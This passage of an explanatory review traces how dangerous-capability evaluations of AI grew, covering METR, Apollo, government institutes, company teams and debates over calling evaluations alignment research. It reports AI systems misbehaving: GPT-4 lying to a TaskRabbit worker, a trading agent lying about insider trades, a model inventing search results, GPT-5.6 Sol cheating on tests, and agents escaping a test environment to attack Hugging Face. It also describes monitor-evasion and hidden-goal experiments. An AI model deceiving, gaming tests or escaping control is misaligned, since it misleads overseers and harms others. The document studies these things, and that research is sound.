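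The classification is also rough. The post's author worked mostly from the names of grants, looked up details only occasionally, and warned that there were definitely errors. Some grants would be hard to classify even with full information. For example, Open Philanthropy's page *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* also lists a separate grant of $358,850 for the Forecasting Research Institute to define and forecast "tripwire" capability evaluations, tests whose results would signal that stronger precautions are needed. That grant could reasonably go under evaluations, forecasting or policy.

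In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for a second programme, this time specifically to improve capability evaluations. It expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million, lasting from six months to two years, in three areas:

- harder benchmarks for capabilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe
- the science of evaluations, such as how much better tools or further training improve a model's results, and whether cheap tests can predict expensive ones
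- ways for outside evaluators to get enough access to models, which stricter security was likely to make harder

The funder's reasoning was mainly about governance. Experts disagreed widely about how capable AI would become, so companies and governments were turning to if-then commitments, which are promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of capability. People can agree on such a promise without agreeing on when, or whether, a model will reach that level. But these commitments depend on measuring capabilities, and the funder worried that evaluations were not mature enough to do this.

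Open Philanthropy particularly wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Many existing tests could not do this. Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, measures skills an attacker would need but does not directly test whether a model can find the most valuable unknown vulnerabilities. Tests were also becoming too easy. The best models scored under 2% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath when it came out, and OpenAI's o3 soon scored 25%. The funder therefore asked for tasks that would take world-class experts days or longer.

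This call defined its subject more strictly than the first. Applicants proposing new benchmarks had to connect the capability to a plausible route to catastrophe. The funder preferred direct tests of a dangerous capability, such as cyberattacks, to tests of the general skills behind it, such as programming. The listed priorities were automating AI research, mastering unfamiliar adversarial environments, undermining human oversight, and cyber-offence. But for the second area, the funder would also consider research on general capabilities if the results were likely to carry over to dangerous ones, so even this programme would produce grants that someone might count as ordinary machine-learning research.

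Philanthropic budgets have grown a lot since these figures. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025, in 226 grants, and would give about $1 billion in 2026. The digest has no separate figure for evaluations. The 68% from 2024 can't be applied to these totals, because it covers only technical research and they cover all of AI safety, including policy. None of the philanthropic figures include government budgets, which pay for AISI and CAISI.

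The shallow review's 2023 estimate of $20 million for capability evaluations covers all non-government funders. The grant analysis finds $19 million for 2024, but that figure covers only one of those funders and also includes general benchmarks. Comparing the two figures therefore gives little evidence about whether funding grew.

### Where the counts agree

The counts use different units, but each rests on a decision about what fits under evaluations.

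| Source | What it counts | Evaluations | Decision that most affects the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Company papers, 2022–24 | 11% | Whether studies of power-seeking and deception are separate |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Technical staff, 2025 | 17%, or 9% without AISI | Whether an organisation can have several categories |
| *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | One funder's technical grants, 2024 | 68% | Whether general benchmarks count |

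In both the paper count and the staff count, evaluations are a substantial minority of technical safety research, and interpretability is larger. Interpretability's lead is fairly robust for papers, where it has more than twice as many. Its lead in staff depends on Anthropic's 40 FTEs, without which it would have 82, fewer than evaluations. The broad evaluations category in the 2025 shallow review makes up 22% to 24% of listed works, a larger share than in either count, mainly because the compilers included red-teaming and many tests of propensity.

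These sources also fit the history in the reviews. Kirchner and colleagues found no cluster for evaluations in 2022, while the counts from 2024 and 2025 each have a category for them. The three specialised organisations in McAleese's table all date from 2023, and Open Philanthropy issued its first call for agent benchmarks that November. A change in reviewers' habits could not have produced new organisations and grants, so at least part of the new category reflects new work.

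The share of that work that concerns dangerous capabilities is much less certain, because all of these categories also cover other topics. A researcher who wanted a figure for dangerous-capability evaluations alone would have to reclassify the papers and grants one by one and ask the organisations what their staff work on.

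## METR, government institutes and company teams

The organisations that run dangerous-capability evaluations describe their work in talks, progress reports and published policies. These sources show more than a headcount does about what the staff test and why. But their authors have an interest in how the work looks, so they are better evidence of aims than of results.

### METR's start inside an alignment organisation

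Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years of research on safety and forecasting, and founded what became METR. According to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. She was also one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective from outside. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano had founded, took in the project as ARC Evals.

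In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes (2023) argued for the project by considering why a company might build an AI system that threatens human survival. The company probably wouldn't do this deliberately. Its leaders might wrongly think the system is safe, or they might know it is risky but expect a competitor to do something dangerous anyway. A reliable test would correct the mistaken belief. It would also ease the pressure to compete if companies agreed in advance what they would do when a model crossed a threshold. Barnes hoped this could provide about an extra year at a time when models were capable enough to help with alignment research.

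Barnes's team designed its tests from threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, the team identified the abilities an AI model would need and turned them into a test with a threshold. The first threshold was autonomous replication, meaning that someone could get an AI model to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Barnes chose it because many threat models include a stage where the AI spreads and becomes hard to stop. She also expected this ability to appear before more extreme ones, such as rapid self-improvement.

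The team connected a language model to a program on a cloud server. The model could reason in writing, run commands, or give a task to a new copy of itself. Possible tasks included sending a phishing email, setting up another language model on a new server, and hiring someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to collect a USB stick and upload its files. The team also planned to train the model to use its tools, because they wanted to know what the model could do at its best. When a task would have involved committing a crime, a person made up a plausible response instead.

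OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did badly. When the team asked it to change its own program to show how many tokens it had left, it sensibly had a copy of itself look for the relevant code. The copy's search returned nothing, but it wrote that it had found matches and reported an invented summary. The model also repeatedly deleted the files on its server. Barnes thought it had too many such problems for further training to fix, though it already managed some of the steps.

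This kind of testing was expensive and partly subjective, because people had to simulate the model's surroundings, judge some of the results and sometimes help the model past an obstacle to see how much further it would get. Barnes wasn't very worried about the expense, because a company spending more than $100 million on training a model could afford to spend over 1% of that on testing it. Subjectivity was a harder problem, since a company would be reluctant to accept a standard if the result could depend on whether the auditor liked the company. The test would also miss some dangerous models, such as one that could help design a biological weapon but couldn't operate a computer on its own.

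Barnes explained why ARC Evals, a team inside an alignment organisation, tested capability before propensity. The models didn't refuse when testers asked them to do dangerous things, so at that point they were safe only because they couldn't do them. Tests of whether models tended to seek power or resist shutdown were easy to run and automate, but Barnes thought it was unclear what to do with the results. Alignment would become part of the safety argument once a model could do a dangerous task but refused.

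The team's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude fell short of this design. The testers worked with early versions of GPT-4 and could not train it further for the tasks. They found it ineffective at replicating on its own, as OpenAI reported when it released the model in March 2023. In the best-known step of the test, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. This showed that a model could deceive someone to complete a task. GPT-4's overall failure to replicate was weaker evidence that it lacked the ability, because Barnes's own threshold was based on what a model could do after further training.

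According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would become independent. It separated from ARC that December. Its new name, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), doesn't include the word "alignment". By March 2024 METR had 20 employees.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR's main concern then shifted from replication to the automation of AI research. The reason, according to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), is that if AI systems can do AI research, nobody can put a reliable limit on how fast they will improve, and it becomes hard to rule out any other dangerous ability. Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, found that companies rarely asked why they should test for automated AI research, but often asked whether a model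 really gave a would-be weapon-maker more help than a Google search.

Research ability is harder to summarise than replication, which can be broken into a list of steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a general measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

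METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. It then normally runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

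Behind this average, results vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR also cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are tidier than most real work, and that the human times are closer to those of a new employee than of someone who knows the project.

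Models improved quickly by this measure. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, and AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate of the model's horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts.

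| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures robust. It had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and even the standard method's interval extends well beyond that. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this judgement partly on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend.

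The case also shows how a model's propensity to take forbidden shortcuts can interfere with a test of its capability. Counting shortcuts as failures may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes makes the score partly a measure of how well the evaluators protected their answers.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's finding that horizons had doubled about every seven months over six years includes some progress through this easier range.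 This problem matters less for recent models, because difficulty rises more steadily above 30 minutes.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which gives further evidence from METR's tests of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR uses the time horizon as a proxy for more dangerous abilities, though it doesn't measure danger directly. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for instance, METR argued that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, with respect to both automated AI research and replication, because its horizon was only modestly longer. This argument works only while the horizon is short. METR couldn't use a long horizon to rule out a catastrophe, though a long horizon wouldn't show that the model could cause one.

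### From testing models to investigating companies

As this kind of reassurance became less reliable, METR began to collect other evidence. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. It also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the evaluation assessed whether GPT-5 or its near successors posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control, which is a broader question than what one model can do.

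By autumn 2025, METR had divided its work into three streams, which were risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring (*Progress Report September-November 2025*, 2025). The capabilities stream combines the older work on autonomy with research on how far AI speeds up AI development. The monitoring stream tests precautions. In one experiment, described in METR's February report (2026), an AI agent worked on an assigned task while pursuing a different one on the side, and a second model tried to catch it. The researchers compared how well the monitoring worked with agents and monitors of different strengths.

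METR also started working inside companies. It looked for ways around the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their AI agents, and investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

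The study uses interviews, staff polls and test scores to measure how AI has changed a company's rate of progress, which is a very different question from whether a language model can copy itself. Some of the evidence is subjective. For example, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive on average.

METR's stated purpose has broadened along with its methods. In 2023, Barnes wanted her team to become good at deciding whether a particular model or deployment threatened human survival. As of December 2026, METR says on its home page that its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. Painter, now METR's president, has called it "humanity's preparedness team" and considers it accountable to the public.

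Companies still control much of the access these evaluations require. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions in response to their review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on private information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

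Anthropic offered better terms in October 2026, giving six METR employees office space, company laptops and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish its findings without approval, apart from limited redactions. This arrangement is the highest of three levels of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio as an example of the lowest level, where evaluators conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

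A right to publish is limited if the evidence is secret. Anthropic redacted the most important data from the November report on its research because it thought the data could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that outside evaluators' access still depends on company policy, which makes them much less independent than bank examiners.

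### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, began with the problem Barnes had postponed. Its founders were mainly worried that a model could appear aligned while deliberately deceiving its developers. They planned to look for this deception by testing models' behavior and by using interpretability to study their internals. In an early demonstration, a GPT-4 agent running a simulated portfolio traded on inside information and then lied to its manager about it.

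Apollo's later tests cover both capability and propensity. They examine whether a model is able to scheme, which requires understanding its situation and planning ahead, and whether it does so when a scenario gives it a reason. In 2025 Apollo also worked with OpenAI to test a way to train models not to act covertly. That project was alignment research in the narrow sense, with Apollo measuring whether the training had worked.

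### The government institutes

Britain and the United States announced institutes around the time of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The British institute grew out of a taskforce to which the government had committed £100 million earlier that year. Its mandate was to test advanced models, do basic research on AI safety and share information with other governments, companies and researchers. It was not a regulator and depended on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to unreleased models.

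The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that develops measurement standards for industry. The institute was supposed to write guidelines for evaluations as well as run them. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, a small fraction of the British sum. Staffing reflected the difference, with about 75 people at the British institute and 10 at the American one in McAleese's 2025 count.

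The British and American governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February. The government said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department made it the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing and asked it to assess foreign AI systems too.

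The change of names had little effect on dangerous-capability evaluations, although the new names suggest a retreat from safety research. These evaluations fit a security agency at least as well as a safety institute. Both institutes kept cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons as priorities, and in Britain it was mainly work on social harms that received less attention.

The institutes differ in how they use their tests. AISI's published work includes tests of cyber and biological abilities, self-replication and the strength of companies' safeguards. Zero Energy is one of its most demanding tests. CAISI's best-known early report under its new name, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It found that the Chinese models performed worse, cost more to use for similar results, and were much easier for attackers to hijack. The report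 was partly a security evaluation and partly a comparison of national competitiveness, so a review would misdescribe CAISI's tests if it filed them all under dangerous capabilities.

AISI is hard to classify because it also funds alignment research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, with foreign government bodies, charities and companies as partners. The fund had grown to £27 million by early 2026. It supports research on how to make a capable model behave as intended, the problem that Barnes set aside.

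AISI is best known for evaluating models, but basic safety research has been part of its job from the beginning, so funding that research is not a change of direction. Anthropic and OpenAI have both contributed to the fund while AISI tests their models, which creates a conflict of interest. The money goes to outside researchers rather than AISI's testers, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

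The institutes and nonprofits also share methods and staff. METR (2026) used Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, when it revised its time horizons that January. METR also works with AISI, belongs to a consortium that NIST set up, and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. Christiano, who founded ARC, became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's board. Because of these ties, similar descriptions of evaluations from several of these organisations are not independent of one another.

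### The company teams

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all test their own models for dangerous capabilities, but they have put their testers in different parts of the company.

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023. At the time, the company divided safety work largely by the kind of model involved. Safety Systems dealt with misuse of current products, Preparedness tested the most advanced models for catastrophic risks, and Superalignment, the main group working on long-term alignment, looked for ways to control future systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024 and spread its work across other teams, but kept Preparedness and its framework.

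OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats "Safety and Alignment" as one of the company's major research areas. The workweeks that researchers recorded in this area rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing staff moved into it, and growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident. The total includes alignment work, so it doesn't show how much dangerous-capability testing grew.

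Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities through its Frontier Red Team, whose work looks quite different from that of its alignment researchers. Postimees' *AI-teadlased arvutitest apokalüptilisi stsenaariume välja võlumas*, an Estonian version of a 2024 Wall Street Journal article, describes the team's Newton Cheng launching a thousand copies of a program, each instructed to break into a simulated computer or website and steal data. One copy reported within minutes that it had succeeded.

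In 2023, Evan Hubinger, of the alignment team, had tried to test whether standard safety training would remove deception from a model. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that he wanted to give a version of Claude a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and then put it through that training. Unlike Cheng's test, which measured what a model could do to others, Hubinger's experiment was about whether a training method could change what a model was trying to do, and it had to start with a dangerous model.

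In 2025 the Frontier Red Team was part of Anthropic's policy department, and its job included telling governments and the public what it found. That makes it the clearest example among the three companies of testing done to support policy. Anthropic also uses the results in its decisions about safeguards.

Google DeepMind puts testing and alignment closest together. In a 2024 summary of its work, the company's AGI Safety and Alignment team listed two main subteams. One worked on alignment, including interpretability and ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The other, Frontier Safety, developed dangerous-capability evaluations and the company's safety framework. Rohin Shah, one of the summary's three authors, had also written a 2020 review of the field, which had no heading for dangerous-capability evaluations.

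### How safety frameworks created steady demand

Safety frameworks gave the company teams a reason to repeat their tests for each new model. Painter says that METR's staff, with advice from Christiano and others, formulated the basic idea for these frameworks in early 2023. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write their own, and by February 2025 up to 20 had made the promise.

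The frameworks explain how testing became an ongoing job, but not why people began doing evaluations, since Barnes's project is older than any of them. A company with a threshold for biological weapons needs a test for that threshold, has to run it again when a model improves, and needs a harder test once models pass the old one. Painter reports that companies often ask METR which evaluations they can use for each threshold and who could run them.

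Painter also claims that frameworks lead companies to hire more security and safety staff. Managers might otherwise see this work as desirable but unnecessary, but under a framework, missing precautions could delay the next model. The mechanism is plausible and Painter has watched companies adopt these policies, but he gives no figures. He is also an interested party, because METR promoted the frameworks, advises companies on writing them and develops tests that the companies use.

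The demand is strongest while companies can argue that their models lack dangerous abilities, which Painter calls an inability argument. To make this argument properly, testers have to give a model increasingly hard tasks until it fails, and show that the failure is informative. He worried that companies instead described their tests as explorations of what a model could do, without saying they had found an upper limit.

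Models were also nearing the limit of what the tests could measure. METR had spent months developing research tasks that take people eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people do in two hours. Painter expected companies to rely more on other evidence, such as monitoring and alignment. Evaluators would still have plenty to do, but more of their work would involve testing safeguards and propensities, as METR's soon did.

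Most of this demand for dangerous-capability evaluations was voluntary. In late 2024, no binding American rule required companies to run such tests or to let outsiders run them, and companies chose how strict to be. The EU's AI Act has since added legal duties for the most capable models. In the United States, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed an agreement with the White House to conduct independent evaluations.

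### How the organisations' divisions compare with the reviews'

The organisations mostly agree with the reviews that testing is a distinct kind of work. They disagree about which other work it belongs with.

| Organisation | Where testing for dangerous capabilities sits | Closest treatment in the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| METR | In a "capabilities" stream, beside risk assessment and monitoring | Evaluations as a separate subject, as in 2025 |
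| AISI | Beside basic safety research and alignment grants | Evaluations as one part of safety research |
| OpenAI, 2023 | In a team separate from alignment | "Safety but not alignment", as in 2023 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | In the policy department | Technical governance |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | In a subteam of the safety and alignment team | Alignment research in the broad sense |

METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave the work a name and dedicated staff independently of the reviewers, which supports the reviewers' decision to create a category. The timing fits the 2023 review, which appeared in the same year as OpenAI's Preparedness team and the two government institutes. It fits the 2025 promotion to a top-level section less well, because the main organisations had been in place for about two years by then. That change owed more to the growing number of papers and the review's new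 layout than to any new institution.

The 2025 review groups capability tests with red-teaming and tests for deception, but METR tests mostly for capability. METR's research on monitoring is closer to what the review calls control. METR may still be known as an "evals" organisation, but a large part of its work now falls outside that category.

An organisation chart is also weak evidence of what kind of work a team does. Companies move teams when a manager leaves or a department grows too large, and the tests can stay the same. For example, moving Anthropic's Frontier Red Team from policy to research would not turn Cheng's thousand hacking programs into alignment research.

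Mission statements have a different weakness, because organisations write them with an audience in mind. On the draft slides for the 2023 talk, the ARC Evals team asked colleagues how to explain that its approach was better than others without sounding "obnoxious/dismissive". The question was not improper, but the talk was partly an appeal for recruits and support. Statements that count against an organisation's interests deserve more trust. METR admitted that its best-known measure had failed to give a robust result for GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions, and neither admission made METR look more authoritative.

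An organisation cannot show that it is independent or that its tests are good just by describing itself and its tests. Outsiders would need to see the tasks, the failed runs and the evidence behind the conclusions, but companies often have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this. Publishing a biological weapons test in full, for example, could help an attacker, so tests are harder for outsiders to check when they closely resemble a real danger.

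## Alignment research, safety research or support for governance

The department a company puts its testers in doesn't settle what kind of research testing is. Researchers have argued about that question directly. One useful example is a 2024 LessWrong discussion, *Paul Christiano named as US AI Safety Institute Head of AI*, in which METR became the test case.

### The exchange about METR

The discussion began when the user habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, said NIST seemed a bad place for alignment research. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, mostly writes standards for things that are objective and that scientists understand well. Alignment and evaluations research both seemed "pre-paradigmatic" to habryka, meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on their basic theories and methods.

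Buck Shlegeris, chief technology officer of Redwood Research, asked why anyone was talking about alignment research, since nothing suggested that Christiano would do any in the job. The job description in NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* supports his point. Christiano was to design and run tests of advanced models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security, and to give guidance on such tests and on reducing risks.

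In reply, habryka said that writing standards for AI would take a lot of cutting-edge research, probably much like METR's, and that METR's work was alignment research. Shlegeris accepted that writing standards might need such research but objected to using the term "alignment research" for research into "whether models can do particular things".

The two then largely stopped disagreeing. Habryka had been using "alignment research" as a synonym for "AI safety research", was willing to switch to the broader term, and thought the worry about NIST was the same with either term. Shlegeris said all the available terms had problems and regretted making so much of the wording.

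One participant suggested that METR and Google DeepMind could work out how to test for dangerous capabilities, and that NIST could then turn the results into explicit standards. Another thought there had been a strong case for putting the institute in the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy, but that this no longer mattered much because an executive order had assigned the job to NIST.

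### Alignment as changing what a model aims at

A reader asked for the narrow definition, and someone replied that alignment research is research into making models aligned, meaning that they do not perform much worse than they can and are not deliberately trying to kill you. ARC's theoretical research counts under this definition, but METR's and Redwood's work does not. Christiano had earlier defined alignment similarly, as working out how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. The government tests were not alignment research under his definition.

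The case for the narrow definition is that finding out what a model can do doesn't change its aims. There is also some sense in having separate names for improving alignment methods and judging whether they are good enough, because the two jobs can conflict. The speaker in *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* describes an alignment researcher's job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they are in, and leaves it to others to make a desperate situation less likely. Beth Barnes was working on safety standards for companies, and the speaker admitted that the plans in the talk would probably not be robust enough to meet them.

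The narrow definition still includes some of evaluators' work, though. Its first condition is that a model should perform about as well as it can, which is also what testers want when they try to elicit its full ability. A method that stops a model from failing on purpose would therefore count as alignment research, even if its inventor only wanted a more accurate test of hacking skills, but the test itself would not.

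People who favour the narrow sense of "alignment" do not always keep to it either. Redwood is not an alignment organisation under the definition given in the discussion, but Shlegeris's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum describes it as "focused on applied alignment research".

Another participant objected that the definition focuses on one way of making AI safe. Suppose researchers could make a model superhumanly good at nanotechnology but too socially inept to think of deceiving its operators. The participant considered this a central example of alignment research, even though it limits an ability without giving the model any particular goal. On this view, researchers should care about the result and be open to any method of achieving it.

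Someone answered that this broad use of "aligned" stretches an ordinary word too far, since an AI could want to murder everyone and still count as aligned if its developers had made sure it couldn't succeed. The objector replied that people call two countries aligned without assuming that either cares about the other. Both uses make sense, but the narrow one is probably how a newcomer would understand "aligned AI", and it makes it easier to say, as Barnes did in 2023, that a model is safe only because it is weak.

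### Broader definitions

The term's history supports the broader use at least as well as the narrower one. Before "AI alignment" caught on, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used "Friendly AI" to mean the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct. According to the same objector, who seems to have known the events well, MIRI wanted a more neutral term because "friendly" suggested that the problem was only to give an AI good values. MIRI worked with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to introduce "alignment", but Russell and later Christiano used it for an AI's goals or intentions. Some people now distinguish intent alignment, which concerns what an AI is trying to do, from outcome alignment, which concerns whether running it turns out well.

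People who use "alignment" broadly still disagree about what it covers. The objector defines alignment research as any work on AI meant to let people "safely do ambitious things" once the systems are capable enough. This includes interpretability, because understanding a model may help people predict and control later ones. It probably excludes work on physically isolating a computer from networks, which changes the AI's surroundings rather than the AI. Dangerous-capability evaluations are hard to classify because they don't change the AI either, but they can help people predict what it will do.

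A paper by Issa Rice and a colleague, quoted in the discussion of *Don't Call It AI Alignment*, defines alignment as the problem of how to "design, train, inspect, and test" highly capable systems so that they produce all and only the outcomes their creators want. Methods for keeping control of a system or restricting its capabilities are classed separately, as AI control. By this definition, a test can be alignment research when it helps developers get the behaviour they intend, but a test used mainly to decide how tightly to restrict a model looks more like control.

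The broadest position is habryka's, that alignment research and AI safety research are the same thing. This leaves no convenient word for work on a model's aims. Another participant in the 2024 discussion avoided this problem by using "AI safety" for measurement and control, "AI alignment" for getting a system to do what its operators want, and "AI value-alignment" for getting it to care about what people need. The three overlap, and this participant placed METR and Redwood mainly under safety. The 2023 shallow review similarly described evaluations as safety but not alignment.

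*Defining alignment research* proposes judging research by general traits that make it useful for preventing misalignment, rather than by topic. One such trait is a focus on the worst case. Most machine-learning research aims to improve a model's average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly care about how badly things could go. Dangerous-capability evaluations fit this standard well. A tester wants to know whether a model can ever complete an attack on a network, so one success in 12 attempts matters even if the average score is low.

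A commenter on *Defining alignment research* preferred to define the field by what researchers are trying to do, because people can judge their own motives more easily than the long-term effects of their work. Under this definition, someone studying neural networks purely out of interest would be doing basic science. The definition gives odd results for evaluations, since a METR employee worried about misaligned AI and a government employee worried about terrorism could run the same test, and only the first would be doing alignment research. Another reader objected that defining the field this way would direct grants to people who had learned to say the right things. That reader would rather have an interpretability team hire someone fascinated by neural networks than someone who cared deeply about AI's effects but found the networks dull.

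### Tests as support for rules

Whether evaluations count as alignment research matters less to people who see them mainly as support for governance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call evaluations an important part of the governance toolkit. A model's abilities emerge in training rather than being designed one by one, and developers discover them, if at all, by testing the finished model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared predicting a model's abilities before training to a "fun guessing game". A government that wants to regulate dangerous models therefore needs someone to test them.

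The tests are one part of a larger plan. The plan also needs standards that specify which precautions each result calls for, and a public that cares enough about those standards that companies feel obliged to follow them. Apollo Research's published theory of change makes this dependence explicit. Its first two assumptions are that regulations require independent outside audits and that they require action when an evaluation gives a worrying result.

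An adviser to ControlAI, a campaign group that warns lawmakers about the risk of extinction from AI, attacked those assumptions in a widely discussed article. The adviser wrote that no such regulation existed, and that evaluators were relying on other people to establish it while drawing money and talent away from that effort.

Several readers disagreed. One listed the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act and a South Korean law, and added that evaluators had often helped get such rules passed. Another pointed to the code of practice for the EU's Act, which calls for external evaluations of models that pose systemic risks. These laws are good evidence against the claim that no regulation exists, but weaker evidence against the adviser's larger complaint, because a law can require tests, or disclosure of the results, without requiring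 a company to stop when a model fails.

Another reply was that regulation and evaluation have a chicken-and-egg problem. Lawmakers find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. They could create a powerful agency and leave it to work out the details, but that takes more political will, and the agency might produce a lot of procedure and little safety. If competent evaluators already exist, a law only has to require cooperation with them.

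That argument is plausible for laws based on signs of danger, but weaker for laws that require proof of safety. Barnett and Thiergart find that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities and, with enough effort from the testers, assess some risks of misuse. But evaluations cannot establish an upper bound or reliably forecast what later models will be able to do, and Barnett and Thiergart think the current approach to evaluations cannot overcome these limits. So a government could reasonably use a test to trigger precautions, but it would need other evidence to decide that a model doesn't need any.

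### Measurement as a research problem

Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* starts from the weakness of the tests. It argues that most scientific and engineering fields go through a similar cycle, in which exploratory research gradually turns into standards rigorous enough for industry norms and laws. Aircraft testing has reached that stage, and passengers can rely on it because engineers test materials for flexibility, resistance to fatigue, and behavior at different temperatures and humidities. Apollo Research wanted model evaluations to reach a similar stage, and wrote the post as a call for coordination rather than a worked-out solution.

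METR similarly says that its top priority is to develop the science of evaluations, and that it doesn't need to be an auditor to succeed. It wants to design procedures that a government, a company's internal team or another outside group could use.

On this view, the distinction between capability and propensity matters less than whether a test can be trusted. When a reader suggested that Apollo's post should have separated the different kinds of tests, one of its authors agreed that subcategories were needed. But he or she defended the broad title, arguing that people need some reason to trust an evaluation's results whatever it measures.

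The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), written by specialists in AI evaluation, supported Apollo's overall message but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". People measured the abilities of AI systems long before anyone worried about language models designing weapons, so safety researchers risk rediscovering known methods and repeating known mistakes. Apollo had invited academics to collaborate, which partly answers this objection. Both sides agree that a science of evaluation is needed but differ on who should build it.

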